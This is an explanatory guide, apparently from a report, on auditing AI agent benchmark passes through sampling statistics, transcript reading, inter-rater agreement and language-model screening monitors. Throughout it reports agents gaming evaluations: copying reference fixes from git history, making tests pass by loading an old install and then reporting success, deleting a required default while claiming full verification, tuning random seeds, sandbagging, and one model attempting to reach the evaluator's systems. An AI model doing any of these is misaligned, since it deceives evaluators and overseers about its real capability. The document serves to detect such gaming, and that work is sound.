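The textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly when the count is this low. (p̂ is the share found in the sample.) If an auditor finds no invalid passes, it shrinks to exactly zero, as if a clean sample proved that there were none. Luo and colleagues use the Wilson interval for this reason:

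[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 invalid passes out of 60, the interval runs from 1.7% to 13.7%, which is about 5 to 38 of the 280 passes. Adding the 18 suspicious cases brings the total to between 23 and 56, or 7% to 18% of all passes, and puts the corrected score between 52.8% and 59.4%. The interval is slightly too wide because the formula does not adjust for the auditors having read more than a fifth of the 280 passes.

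The auditors can be fairly confident that 64% is too high, but they don't know whether the model should have scored 53% or 59%. If the decision depends on that difference, they need to read more of the passing runs that didn't look suspicious.

Stratifying improved the precision only a little. A simple random sample of 100 passes containing 10 invalid ones would have given an interval of 5.5% to 17.4%, which is about one percentage point wider. Stratifying helped more by giving the auditors 21 invalid passes to use in locating the faults in the test, instead of the 10 or so they could expect from a simple random sample.

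Auditors who cared only about precision would divide their reading differently. The standard rule in survey statistics is to make the number read from each group proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the group's size and p is its invalid share. With these figures, the auditors would read about 25 of the 40 suspicious passes and 75 of the others. They would have to guess the shares beforehand, perhaps from an earlier audit, and a bad guess would make the estimate somewhat less precise but wouldn't bias it.

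### Which groups to use

The best strata separate passes that are likely to be invalid from the rest. Stevenson notes that stratifying gives a more precise estimate than simple random sampling when the members of each stratum are similar and the strata differ from one another.

In their log-analysis guide, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs of different lengths, because behaviour can vary a lot with length. Where scores are graded, they suggest reading the highest- and lowest-scoring runs, along with those that barely passed or barely failed. They also recommend tasks on which repeated attempts by the same model got very different scores. If an agent fails a task nine times and then passes, it may have tried an honest new idea or found a shortcut.

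For agents, the guide adds runs that came close to a message or step limit, runs with tool errors, and runs that show the warning signs described earlier, such as passing in very few steps or solving a hard task when the model fails easy ones. It advises deliberately reading more runs from any category that is rare but important.

An auditor can't use all of these as separate strata. Three lengths, three levels of difficulty and two ranges of step counts make 18 groups, so a sample of 60 would have only three or four passes in each. It is usually more practical to put every pass with a strong warning sign into one group and divide the rest by a single feature, such as difficulty. Each pass must belong to exactly one group. If a short run on a hard task were in two groups, the weights would count it twice.

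The groups have to cover all the passes, including those that don't look suspicious. Dubois and colleagues similarly recommend that when an automated screen reports only the runs it flags, people also read some unflagged runs to measure what the screen misses.

The auditor also has to sample from the set of runs that matches the score in question. Luo and colleagues found violations on 22 of the 66 SWE-bench Pro tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 passed, or 33%. To compare models fairly, they also calculated the rate on the 49 tasks that both Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 passed, which was 24% for Opus 4.7. An auditor correcting Opus 4.7's own score would have to start from all 66 tasks.

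Dubois and colleagues suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts, or only the five or so turns before and after a moment of interest, to cover more transcripts in the same time. This works well for learning what a set of runs looks like, but it is risky for judging passes because an agent may find the answer in the middle of a long run, as Poolside's agent did when it was still searching for a published solution at step 137. If partial reading reveals only half of the invalid passes, the auditor has to read about twice as many transcripts for the same chance of finding one.

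The guide says this kind of reading is exploratory and can't provide rigorous evidence on its own. An auditor can use it to form ideas about what is going wrong, then draw a proper sample to measure how often it happens.

### Several passes on one task

Many evaluators run each task several times. If a task has a leaked answer or a weak grader, that flaw is present in every run, so an auditor learns much less from reading five passes on one task than from reading one pass on each of five tasks.

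Vets have the same problem with animals in herds, since cows in one herd share their food, housing and infections. Statisticians describe the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of all variation that comes from differences between groups. If ρ is 0, two passes on the same task are no more alike than any other two passes. If it is 1, all the passes on a task are valid or all of them are invalid. When the auditor reads b passes on each task, the sample is worth its nominal size divided by the design effect:

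design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Suppose an auditor reads 60 passes, five on each of 12 tasks, and ρ is 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the 60 passes carry about as much information as 60 / 4.2 ≈ 14 independent ones. If all 60 are valid, the upper limit on the invalid-pass share is about 19%. Applying the rule of three to 60 would wrongly give 5%.

Agents' results on repeated runs of one task can be strongly correlated. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave agents questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that use tools, 64 times each. The correlation ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. By comparison, Stevenson gives typical values of 0 to 0.05 for non-infectious diseases in groups of animals or people, and says that values above 0.4 are uncommon.

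The GAIA figures measure whether runs reach the right answer, so they don't show how strongly invalid passes cluster by task. Some evidence suggests this clustering can be very strong. METR found one task on which OpenAI's o3 eventually reward-hacked in every run METR generated, and the four confirmed cases in the Occamy-1.0 audit all came from one task. But a shortcut that an agent finds only occasionally would produce a much lower correlation between runs of the same task.

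Auditors should therefore sample tasks first and then choose one pass at random from each. Mustahsan and colleagues derive the same rule for running evaluations. With n tasks and T runs on each, the variance of the average score is:

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between runs on the same task. If the total number of runs, nT, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, and the only way to reduce the variance is to use more tasks. In their example, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs on 10 tasks, if the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Once the auditor has read a pass on every task that has one, extra reading has to go to second passes.

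Reading several passes on one task saves time because the auditor has already studied the instructions and the reference solution. Suppose the first pass on a task takes 60 minutes to judge and each further one takes 20. In 20 hours, an auditor could read one pass on each of 20 tasks, or five passes on each of eight tasks with a little time left over. If ρ is 0.8, the 40 passes on eight tasks give about as much information as 10 independent ones, so reading 20 separate tasks is much better. If ρ is 0.1, they give about as much as 29, so reading five per task is better. For leaked answers and weak graders, it is safer to assume a high correlation.

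Choosing one pass per task makes weights necessary, because a task with ten passes contributes ten times as much to the total as a task with one, but only one pass from each is sampled. Suppose ten tasks have ten valid passes each, and ten others have one invalid pass each. The true invalid share is 10 out of 110 passes, or 9%, but half of the sampled passes are invalid. Weighting each sampled pass by the number of passes on its task gives the correct 9%.

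Auditors also need to count runs and tasks separately. Luo and colleagues count a task as a violation if any of its passing runs was a violation, and they note that this can affect comparisons between models with different numbers of attempts. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.7 had three attempts per task and Fable 5 had one. If each passing run had an independent 10% chance of being a violation, a task with three passing runs would have a 27% chance of being counted.

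Repair tasks from the same software project often share a container design, so a leak in one may exist in all of them. An auditor who can read only 30 passes should spread those passes over as many projects as possible.

### Failed runs as a comparison

Failed runs don't count toward the invalid-pass share, but reading some of them helps an auditor avoid mistaking ordinary behaviour for the cause of success. Suppose the agent searched the project's history in 12 of 60 sampled passes. If it also did so in 11 of 60 failed runs, searching may just be part of how this agent works. If it did so in only one of the failed runs, the auditor has a much better reason to examine what the searches returned.

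The best comparison for a passing run is a failed run by the same model on the same task, because the instructions, environment and grader are then identical. If the agent looked up the fix in the run that passed and tried to write it in the run that failed, the pass probably depended on the lookup. One pair proves little, since results vary by chance, but the same difference on many tasks would be strong evidence.

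Failed runs can also reveal attempted shortcuts. If an agent makes a typo while trying to overwrite the grader, the run fails, but the loophole is still there for the next agent. METR found many failed attempts of this kind.

### METR's search in 2025

In June 2025, METR described how it had searched for reward hacking in its tests of o3. On RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks, METR's staff looked for runs with unusually high scores and read them by hand.

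They found reward hacking among the high scores in three task families (groups of closely related tasks), then read every o3 run in those families, whatever its score. This turned up far more cases than reading only the high scores, because many of the hacks had failed and left the run with an ordinary score.

METR could not look for scores that stood out on HCAST, its set of software tasks, so it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the runs instead. METR asked the model to point to any step that involved cheating or an unintended way to get a high score, and to estimate the probability that the agent had cheated on purpose. Both methods produced a great many false alarms, and METR used them only to choose runs for people to read.

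METR reported that o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench. It suggested that o3 may have hacked RE-Bench more because it could see the entire scoring function, and that task difficulty or the different software around the model might also have contributed.

The difference in search methods could explain part of the gap. On RE-Bench, people read every run in the affected families, while on HCAST they read only the runs a language model had flagged, and METR called that model's instructions crude. If every hack in a RE-Bench family failed, no suspicious high score would have led METR to read the rest of that family's runs, so the RE-Bench figure could also be too low. Because METR counted failed hacks, neither figure is an invalid-pass share.

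Looking for runs similar to a known bad one is a very good way to find more cases, but an auditor who is also estimating the share of passing runs that are bad should record these extra cases separately. The auditor chose them because of what the sample revealed, so adding them to the sample would inflate the estimate, just as pooling suspicious and random passes would.

METR also ran a pilot with OpenAI that combined targeted and random selection. OpenAI ran METR's language-model classifier on the hidden reasoning from 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3, then gave METR the 15 cases with the highest scores and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged cases contained reasoning about reward hacking. Ten random cases are too few to show how many the classifier missed. Even if none of the ten had contained such reasoning, up to 26% of the 2,737 cases they were drawn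 from could have, at 95% confidence.

### Estimating what both methods missed

METR compared its two methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Together they found five cases of reward hacking. Both methods found two of these, the language model alone found another two, and the search for high scores alone found one.

Ecologists have a way to estimate an unseen total from this kind of overlap, called capture-recapture. To count the fish in a lake, they catch 100, mark them and put them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish they catch have marks, the first catch was apparently about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500. With n₁ cases found by one method, n₂ by the other and m by both, the estimated total is:

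n₁ × n₂ / m

In METR's comparison, the search for high scores found three cases and the language model found four, including two that the search had also found. The estimated total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, which suggests that the two methods together missed one case. It also suggests that the search found about half of all the cases and the language model about two-thirds.

Those numbers are too small to give a precise estimate. If the two methods had shared one case instead of two, the estimate would have been 12. If there were 26 cases in total, two methods that found three and four of them would still have about a 5% chance of finding at least two of the same cases. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no missed cases to about 21.

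The estimate also depends on three assumptions. The first two are that both methods search the same runs and that people can tell real cases from false alarms. Both probably held, since METR used one dataset and described all five cases as actual examples. The third assumption, that a case found by one method is no more likely than any other to be found by the second, is doubtful. A blatant hack may both raise the score sharply and be easy for a language model to recognise, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

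Some hacks may be impossible for either method to catch, because they earn ordinary scores and look too much like normal programming for the language model to flag. Capture-recapture can't count such cases. METR concluded from the disagreements between its methods that it might have found far fewer cases than there were. The calculation supports that possibility, but it can't show that the shortfall was large.

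An auditor can avoid most of this problem by using a random sample as one of the two methods, because random selection doesn't favour blatant cases. In the earlier example with 320 passes, the auditors found 18 invalid passes by following warning signs, and estimated from a random sample that about 14 more had no warning sign. The warning signs had therefore caught about 56% of the estimated total. This estimate doesn't assume that obvious and subtle cases are equally easy to flag, but it does depend on the auditors recognising an invalid pass when they read one.

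## Reading a passing run and deciding whether it counts

An auditor does better to study the task first, then look at what the agent submitted, and then work backwards to find where the content came from. Reading straight through from the first message mostly gives the auditor the agent's own account of its work. The Ansible locale task, which Claude Opus 4.7 passed by copying the project's own fix, is simple enough to follow through every step.

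### Learning the task

To decide whether an agent broke the rules, an auditor needs to see every rule the agent was given. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that these rules can be hard to reconstruct, because the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider may each add instructions. Scale AI explains that, for SWE-bench Pro, human experts turn the original code changes and discussion into a problem statement and a list of requirements, sometimes with a description of the interface. The auditor should also read the reference solution and find out whether the agent had internet access.

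Next, before looking at the submission, the auditor writes down what an honest solution must do. For the locale task, the project's published code is a good guide. In a later release of Ansible, the function in *locale.py* finds the computer's "locale" command, runs it to list the installed locales, and returns the first installed locale on a preference list. Callers can supply their own list. If nothing matches, the function returns "C", a basic locale that is always available. The agent also had to connect the function to *basic.py*, an existing file that needed it.

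The project's tests check less than this. Ansible's *test_locale.py*, also from a later release, has five tests. Each gives the function a made-up list of installed locales and checks which one it picks. The "locale" command works in all five, so a function that crashed when the command was missing would still pass. An auditor who took the tests as the definition of the task wouldn't think to check for that crash.

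The list should separate what the task requires from what the reference solution happens to contain. The tests import the function by its exact name, get_best_parsable_locale, so finding that name in the submission means nothing if the instructions supplied it. Comments, variable names and the order of statements are mostly free choices, so a close match with the reference there needs an explanation.

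Some tasks need a specialist reader. METR found that reward hacking can be easy to recognise when the model describes its strategy, but that in other cases the reader has to know the task and read the code carefully. Someone who has never written a GPU kernel will struggle to tell a clever optimisation from a trick that works only on the test.

### Working back from the submission

The auditor checks the submission against the list, running the code where possible instead of relying on the agent's report. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 found that its change to Ansible had broken a test. It then found that the tests passed if Python loaded an older, installed copy of Ansible without the change, and it reported that all tests passed.

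The auditor then picks out the parts of the submission that made it pass and searches the transcript for the first appearance of each. In the locale run, the agent used git to list every change to locale.py, including changes outside its own branch. The file did not exist in the code the agent was given, so any history of it had to come from later commits. The agent found the commit that added the file and printed the new versions of locale.py and basic.py, which contained the whole reference solution.

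Automatic text comparison can support a finding that an agent copied code, but it can't rule out copying. For the user-account module that GPT-5.6 copied, Luo and colleagues measured 78% similarity for the identifiers but only 45% for the text as a whole, because the agent had reworded the documentation, changed the quotation mark style and merged some statements.

The auditor next asks whether the run would have passed without the suspicious step. The locale run would not have, because the agent took its solution from the printed files. Other runs are harder to judge. Suppose an agent writes its own function at message 30, reads the official fix at message 40, and then changes only a comment. The auditor can grade the message-30 version. If it passes, the agent had solved the task before the lookup, and the auditor can record the lookup as misconduct without rejecting the pass. If the agent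 rewrote its function after reading the fix and the earlier version fails, the pass depended on the fix, even if the agent might eventually have found the answer by itself.

Replaying a command and rerunning the task test different things. A replay in the original container confirms that the command prints the fix. When Luo and colleagues replayed it in a container without the later history, git rejected it as a "bad revision". A fresh run in that container tests whether the model can solve the task without the lookup, and Opus 4.7 did. That second pass is a new result and doesn't make the first one valid.

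Retesting can also show whether a pass depended on chance. On a Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a winning program for Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. It read the simulator's source code and saw that the random numbers depended on a checksum of the competing programs. It then gave one instruction an extra number that didn't affect how the program played, tried a range of values, and kept the best. In the results Luo and colleagues quote, its wins against one opponent ranged from 23 to 40 in 100 rounds. An auditor could run the final program with many other random seeds. If its average falls below the pass mark, the agent passed by selecting favorable random numbers.

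### Recording the verdict

An auditor should record the message numbers that support the verdict so that someone else can check it in minutes. CAISI had its automated reviewers return message numbers for this reason, and it kept human-assigned labels for later use. In Poolside's git-history example, the evidence is in steps 18, 19 and 20, where the agent searched for, opened and printed the later change.

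Every run should get the same questions. UK AISI, after analysing 6,390 transcripts of hacking tasks, wrote that a tighter protocol for manual review would have helped, one that recorded whether each feature was present or absent and how often it occurred. Without this, a missing note could mean either that the reader checked and found nothing or that the reader never checked. For the locale run, a record might look like this:

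| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Does the submission do what the task requires? | Yes |
| Where did the decisive content come from? | Ansible's own fix, in the project's later history |
| Which messages show this? | The search of the history and the commands that printed the fix, each with its number |
| Would the pass survive without that step? | No |
| What did a retest show? | The command fails once the later history is gone, and the model can then solve the task itself |
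| Verdict | Invalid |
| Was it deliberate? | Yes: the agent searched for the change and then opened it |

Auditors should mark each pass as valid, invalid or unclear. A pass is unclear when a missing fact could change the auditor's judgement, and the auditor should write down what that fact is. Auditors should report unclear passes separately in the results. If an auditor reads 100 passes and finds 80 valid, 8 invalid and 12 unclear, the invalid share in the sample is between 8% and 20%.

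### Why intent is a separate question

Luo and colleagues call an unearned pass a violation only if the transcript gives direct evidence of three things: a mechanism, intent, and relevance to the grade. A mechanism is a concrete way of bypassing or manipulating the evaluation, or a deliberate misrepresentation. Intent means that the agent knowingly chose the mechanism, and it is not required if the act is deceptive in itself. The mechanism is relevant if it affected, or was meant to affect, the grading or the submitted answer. The locale run meets all three requirements.

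A task from Flipt, an open-source program, shows why whether a pass counts shouldn't depend on the agent's intent. The instructions required a version field to default to "1.0" if the user left it out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 set that default, saw existing tests fail, and removed it. It then reported that it had verified all the requirements. The grader never checked the default, so the run passed, and Luo and colleagues classed it as a violation because the agent knew about the gap. If the agent had overlooked the requirement, it could have passed with the same code. That pass would be just as invalid, but it would be much weaker evidence about the model's honesty.

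A pass that Luo and colleagues label "unearned" can still be valid. They also use the label for deliberate attempts at gaming that had no effect on the grade, and for patches that change files well outside the task. An agent can do either and still solve the task properly. Anyone correcting a score from their figures should check the individual labels first.

One default is to count a pass as legitimate unless a judge finds evidence against it. This protects honest runs, since a reader who is looking for cheating can find something odd in almost any long transcript. But it also counts invalid passes as valid when they leave no evidence, which makes the measured share of invalid passes too low. This default can also distort comparisons between models. If one provider hides its model's reasoning and another publishes it, the first model leaves less evidence of intent and may look more honest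 than it is.

Sediqin and colleagues used the opposite default on Agents' Last Exam, where they trusted a pass only after it met four conditions. This default rejects many valid passes. An auditor can avoid choosing between the two defaults by reporting unclear passes separately, so that readers can calculate the score with or without them.

### Hard cases

Poolside's agent borrowed ideas from smallpt, a small published renderer, and might not have solved its graphics task without it. The pass can still count, since a programmer doing the same job could have used smallpt too. But the auditor still has to compare the submission with smallpt's code, because a list of web searches may not show whether the agent copied code or only borrowed ideas.

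A GPT-5.5 run on another Terminal-Bench graphics task is more doubtful. The agent compared its image with the target and then added a line of code that corrected certain pixels in one row. According to Luo and colleagues, this raised the similarity from 0.988 to 0.994, above the pass mark of 0.99. They judged the pass unearned but found too little evidence to call it a violation. The two figures have slightly different labels in the agent's output, so an auditor should first run the grader's own comparison with and without the added line. If the run passes only with that line, the verdict depends on whether the task was to reproduce one picture or to write a program that renders it properly.

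In many runs of a METR programming task, the agent wrongly assumed that it had been given the answers to some contest questions and wrote code to read them. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because the behaviour looked like something the model had learned in training, though it doubted whether looking for answers that don't exist is really cheating. Deciding whether a pass counts is much easier, because the search found nothing and so can't have produced the pass. The pass should be judged on the rest of the work.

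In another task, METR told models to use only a small set of operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, but they often used forbidden ones and got very high scores. METR left the task out of its analysis because it couldn't tell whether the models were exploiting a weak grader or had forgotten the instruction. The instruction was clear, so a score obtained with forbidden operations is invalid whatever the model's intent.

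Sometimes a run breaks a rule that is too strict. CAISI used to tell agents on CVE-Bench to use only the information and files provided, although it considered downloading the target's source code reasonable, since human researchers do the same. An agent that downloaded the code broke the written rule without undermining the measurement. CAISI has since rewritten the rule to allow source code but forbid published exploits and analyses of the vulnerability, and its automated reviewers now raise fewer false alarms.

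One SWE-bench Pro prompt included the line "you DON'T have to modify the testing logic or any of the tests". The agent changed a test file anyway, and Luo and colleagues' judge called the pass unearned. But "don't have to" doesn't forbid the edit, and the edit matters to the score only if it affected the grade. When an instruction can reasonably mean two things, auditors should choose one reading, apply it to every model, and recheck any verdicts they gave before choosing it. They shouldn't accuse an agent of breaking a rule if it could reasonably have read the instruction differently.

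### Hiding what might sway the reader

A reader who has heard that a model cheats will find its transcripts more suspicious. Removing the model's name helps, but its writing style can still reveal which model it is. In UK AISI's study, one model used emotional or idiomatic language in about 30% of its messages, and another left more than 75% of its commentary messages empty. Dubois and colleagues also recommend showing the runs in random order and hiding both the output of any automated screen and the result the researchers expect.

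Evaluators disagree about whether to hide the grade from reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues audited the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, by asking language models whether the grader should have accepted each submission. The models saw the instructions, transcript, submission and expected answer, but not the grade. Their reviews and a manual check uncovered errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. CAISI, however, found that its reviewers did better when they knew the grade.

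Readers can get both benefits by working in two stages. They first decide whether the agent did the task, without knowing the grade, and then see the grade and decide whether any shortcut affected it. This only works if the sample includes some failed runs, since a reader who knows that every run passed already knows the grades.

Dubois and colleagues suggest that one careful reader is enough for objective facts, while subjective judgements need several. For example, whether a command printed the official fix is objective, but whether an agent copied a program or only learned from it is partly a matter of opinion, and so is intent. Two people should therefore judge these subjective cases independently before discussing them.

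### Why 34 agreements out of 39 gave a kappa of 0.25

Two of the researchers on Scale AI's study independently labelled 39 runs as legitimate or unearned. They agreed on 34, or 87%, yet their kappa was only 0.25. Kappa measures how much better two readers agree than they would by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Luo and colleagues add that the same reader was stricter in every disagreement, and that the two agreed on 31 runs when they also had to separate violations from other unearned passes. Only one set of counts fits all these figures:

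| | Lenient reader: unearned | Lenient reader: legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reader: unearned | 33 | 5 |
| Strict reader: legitimate | 0 | 1 |

The strict reader called 38 of the 39 runs unearned, and the lenient reader called 33 unearned. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed about 83% of the time. Their actual agreement was 4 percentage points higher, about a quarter of the 17-point improvement possible.

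The low kappa comes largely from the lopsided sample. If the readers had agreed on 17 unearned passes and 17 legitimate ones, with the same five disagreements, kappa would have been about 0.75. Luo and colleagues report an adjusted kappa of 0.74, which assumes chance agreement of 50%. When the readers used three labels, their agreement fell to 79% but kappa rose to 0.54, because they were less likely to agree by chance with more labels in use.

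The low figure deserves attention. At least one reader called the pass legitimate in only six cases, and both did in just one of them. The sample therefore gives good evidence that the two readers recognise the same unearned passes, but almost none that they would clear the same legitimate ones. That matters because most passes in the full study were legitimate, with a final verdict of unearned for only about 9% of the tasks that models passed. A better sample for checking readers would include many more passes with no warning signs.

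Auditors should publish the four counts along with kappa, since the counts show where the readers disagreed. Here the disagreements were all in the same direction, which suggests the readers had different standards and weren't simply careless. They could probably resolve much of the disagreement by discussing the five runs and writing a clearer rule.

High agreement between readers doesn't prove that they are right. If two readers both skip the git commands, they will agree that the locale run was valid, even though its solution was copied. To measure how many invalid passes readers miss, an organiser can slip in runs already known to be valid or invalid, such as the legitimate rerun and the copied locale solution.

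### What the transcript cannot show

AISI found that asking a model what it did is an unreliable way to fill gaps in a transcript. In its July 2026 study of hacking tests, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and models didn't consistently admit it when asked. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding.

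Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2025, METR asked OpenAI's o3 whether one of its reward-hacking plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. But on some other tasks, it reliably claimed that its hacks were what the user wanted. An auditor can therefore use an admission to find the right part of a transcript, but a denial is very weak evidence that the model didn't cheat.

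Written reasoning has the same weakness. AISI found that models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Reasoning like that is strong evidence of intent, but its absence doesn't show that the agent acted innocently.

Agents can also act outside the log. An agent may hand part of its work to sub-agents, and if the harness doesn't save their messages, the auditor sees only what they reported back. *Transect* (2026) describes software that analyses long runs and can include sub-agents only as far as the original logs allow. In a hacking test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model set off a security alert by running code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

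An answer remembered from training is even harder to detect. Luo and colleagues reran the locale task in a container that an automated repair had cleaned, and again judged the pass legitimate because the agent never reached the fix. Their summary quotes the loop that picks a locale. The loop goes through each "pref" in "preferences", checks whether it is in "available", and stores the match as "found". Ansible's published code contains the same loop with the same names. The model may have remembered it, or it may have chosen obvious names for a very short piece of code. Rereading the transcript can't settle which, because it would be the same in both cases.

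AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in those results without being caught. That claim is reasonable for cheating its reviewers could recognise, but it can't cover an answer the model remembered or an action that nobody logged.

### Checks from outside the transcript

Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, can catch solutions that fit only the visible tests. CAISI suggests tests that check different values, so that code with hard-coded answers fails. For the locale function, a held-out test could check how the function behaves when the "locale" command is missing. The evaluator has to write such a test from the original task, not from today's code. In Ansible's later release, the function returns "C" when the command is missing, unless the caller asks for an error. The second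 honest rerun raised an error, so a test based on the later release would have failed it, perhaps unfairly. Held-out tests also don't catch copied or remembered solutions, because those are usually correct.

Network logs record downloads that the transcript misses. Poolside is adding records of agents' network requests to its review tools. The auditor can match each connection to a tool call by its time. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a basic log shows the site but not the page. To see which file the agent fetched, the evaluator has to route the traffic through a server that can decrypt and record it.

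The best way to check for memorization is to test the model on new tasks. If a model passes 60% of a benchmark's old tasks but only 45% of equally hard tasks written after its training ended, memorization may explain about a quarter of its passes on the old ones. The comparison doesn't show which passes those were, and it becomes less reliable the more the two sets differ in difficulty.

Changing an old task slightly can give evidence about a single solution. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should ask whether an agent would still succeed after a small change to its software or environment, and the same idea works for the task itself. An evaluator could tell the agent to prefer American English over the "C" locales, which reverses the start of Ansible's original order, and change the tests to match. An agent that works from the instructions should have no trouble. If an agent submits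 the original order anyway, it is probably repeating code it has seen before.

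## Screening every passing run with language models

At an hour per run, one person would need about two years to judge the 3,810 passing runs that Luo and colleagues analysed. Some runs take far longer. *Transect* describes an AI research task on which one agent and its sub-agents generated almost 13 million tokens, which would take roughly 650 hours to read at an ordinary pace. People can manage to read a random sample, but it is likely to miss rare cases. Many evaluators therefore have a language model read every run and pick out the suspicious ones for people to judge.

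### From pattern search to human review

The part of a screen that takes the least compute is a pattern search, in which an ordinary program looks for fixed strings or commands. Luo and colleagues' search looks for contact with outside hosts, access to files that the grader depends on, and commands that read a project's history. When it finds a suspicious git command, it compares the command's output with the submission, since a match suggests that the agent used what it saw.

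Searching for fixed patterns raises irrelevant flags and misses real problems. The search raised its git-history flag on the graphics run in which GPT-5.5 corrected a few pixels to reach the pass mark, although the history played no part in the verdict. It raised no flag when Claude Fable 5 took a date from a clinical trial it had recognised as being about Ebola, even though it had also found the malaria trial it should have used. Luo and colleagues therefore send every passing run to a language model and give it the flags only as hints.

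The language model needs a rubric. CAISI writes one for each benchmark, listing the known ways to cheat and giving examples of what to include and exclude under each. For CVE-Bench, one category might include downloading a published exploit but exclude downloading the target's source code. The rubric also has an "other" category for cheating that fits nowhere else, and a separate label for cheating that directly produced the pass.

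CAISI deliberately started with a rubric that was too broad, asking reviewers to flag, for instance, any internet search or any successful solution that differed from the expected one. Its staff then read the flagged runs and tightened the rubric. This order makes sense because staff can spot and remove false alarms as they read, but they wouldn't see the runs that a narrow rubric missed.

The screening model gets the transcript, the reference solution, and the original grade. The prompt has to mark clearly where the transcript begins and ends, because Dubois and colleagues found that screening models sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading it.

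Models often overlook material in the middle of a long text, so many screens split transcripts into chunks. METR repeats the first five messages in every chunk so that the screening model has the task in context. But an agent may look up a fix in one chunk and copy it in another, and then neither chunk is conclusive by itself.

CAISI's reviewers return a confidence from 1 to 10 for each category that applies, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages. Dubois and colleagues recommend requiring such citations because models sometimes claim that a transcript contains something it doesn't.

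The citations are only a starting point for the person who checks the flag. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) asked models to list every command that was part of a hack in 169 runs, some containing hacks the researchers had inserted. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of those commands on average, and only 55% of the commands it listed were part of a hack. A person who checks only the cited messages could easily clear a run that contains a hack or miss the step that mattered most.

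A cut-off then turns the scores into flags. The same cut-off won't work for every screen, because models use the scale differently. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets a separate cut-off for each judge in each environment, so that 5% of honest runs are wrongly flagged.

### Three reviewers or two opposing judges

CAISI has three models review each run independently and averages their confidence scores. In its published results, it counts a detection if the average is at least 5. A run scored 9, 8 and 1 counts because its average is 6, but a run scored 10, 1 and 1 averages only 4 and doesn't count.

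Averaging mainly guards against one model's occasional mistakes. CAISI also looks for runs on which the reviewers disagree and rewrites the rubric rules that caused the disagreement. But averaging usually discards a cheat that only one reviewer spots, even if that reviewer is certain and right.

Scale AI's design is built around opposition. A primary judge reads the run with the pattern-search flags, the grader's output and the submission, and labels the pass legitimate, unearned or a violation. What happens next depends on the label:

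| Primary judge's label | Second judge's job | Does the second judge see the earlier verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Try to establish a violation | No |
| Unearned or violation | Test whether the cited evidence holds | Yes, with the reasons for it |

If the two judges disagree, another model arbitrates. This process changed 7.9% of cases, or about 300 if the figure covers all 3,810 runs. Only about 9% of passed tasks ended up with an unearned verdict, so the second judge and the arbiter could have had a large effect on the study's results, depending on how many changes went in each direction.

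This design guards against accusations that the transcript doesn't support and against clean verdicts based on too shallow a reading. Hiding a clean verdict from the second judge makes its reading more independent. A judge reviewing an accusation has to see the reasons for it to check them.

In the cases that Luo and colleagues print, the primary judge is Claude Opus 5 and the second is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Using models from two companies is a sensible precaution because language models sometimes overrate their own output or that of similar models.

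For an audit that people will complete by reading the flagged runs, CAISI's design is simpler, and its scores can be used to rank the runs. Scale AI's design is better for producing a verdict on every run, because a model checks each accusation before anyone relies on it. Neither design can find evidence that isn't in the transcript, such as signs that the agent remembered the answer from training.

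### METR's test of its own monitors

To measure how many cheats a screen catches, an evaluator needs runs in which it is already known whether the model cheated. In October 2025, METR released such a collection, MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), with 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks.

METR found reward hacking by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and running language-model classifiers. People reviewed every case before METR included it, which left 103 unprompted examples. People also confirmed that 1,014 other runs were honest. METR presumes another 8,229 are honest, but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong and left these runs out of its tests. In most of the remaining runs, METR had told a model to underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging.

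METR then gave the reviewed transcripts to several language models with a simple prompt and asked for a score from 0 to 10. The best monitor, GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking. This means it would score a randomly chosen hacking run above a randomly chosen honest run about 96% of the time, counting ties as half.

A screen also needs a cut-off, and METR chose one that falsely flagged 5% of honest runs, about as many as its staff could review during an evaluation. At that cut-off, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging, which METR summarises as 80% to 90%. The 87% is based on only 103 hacking runs, so its 95% interval is roughly 79% to 92%, even if those runs are typical.

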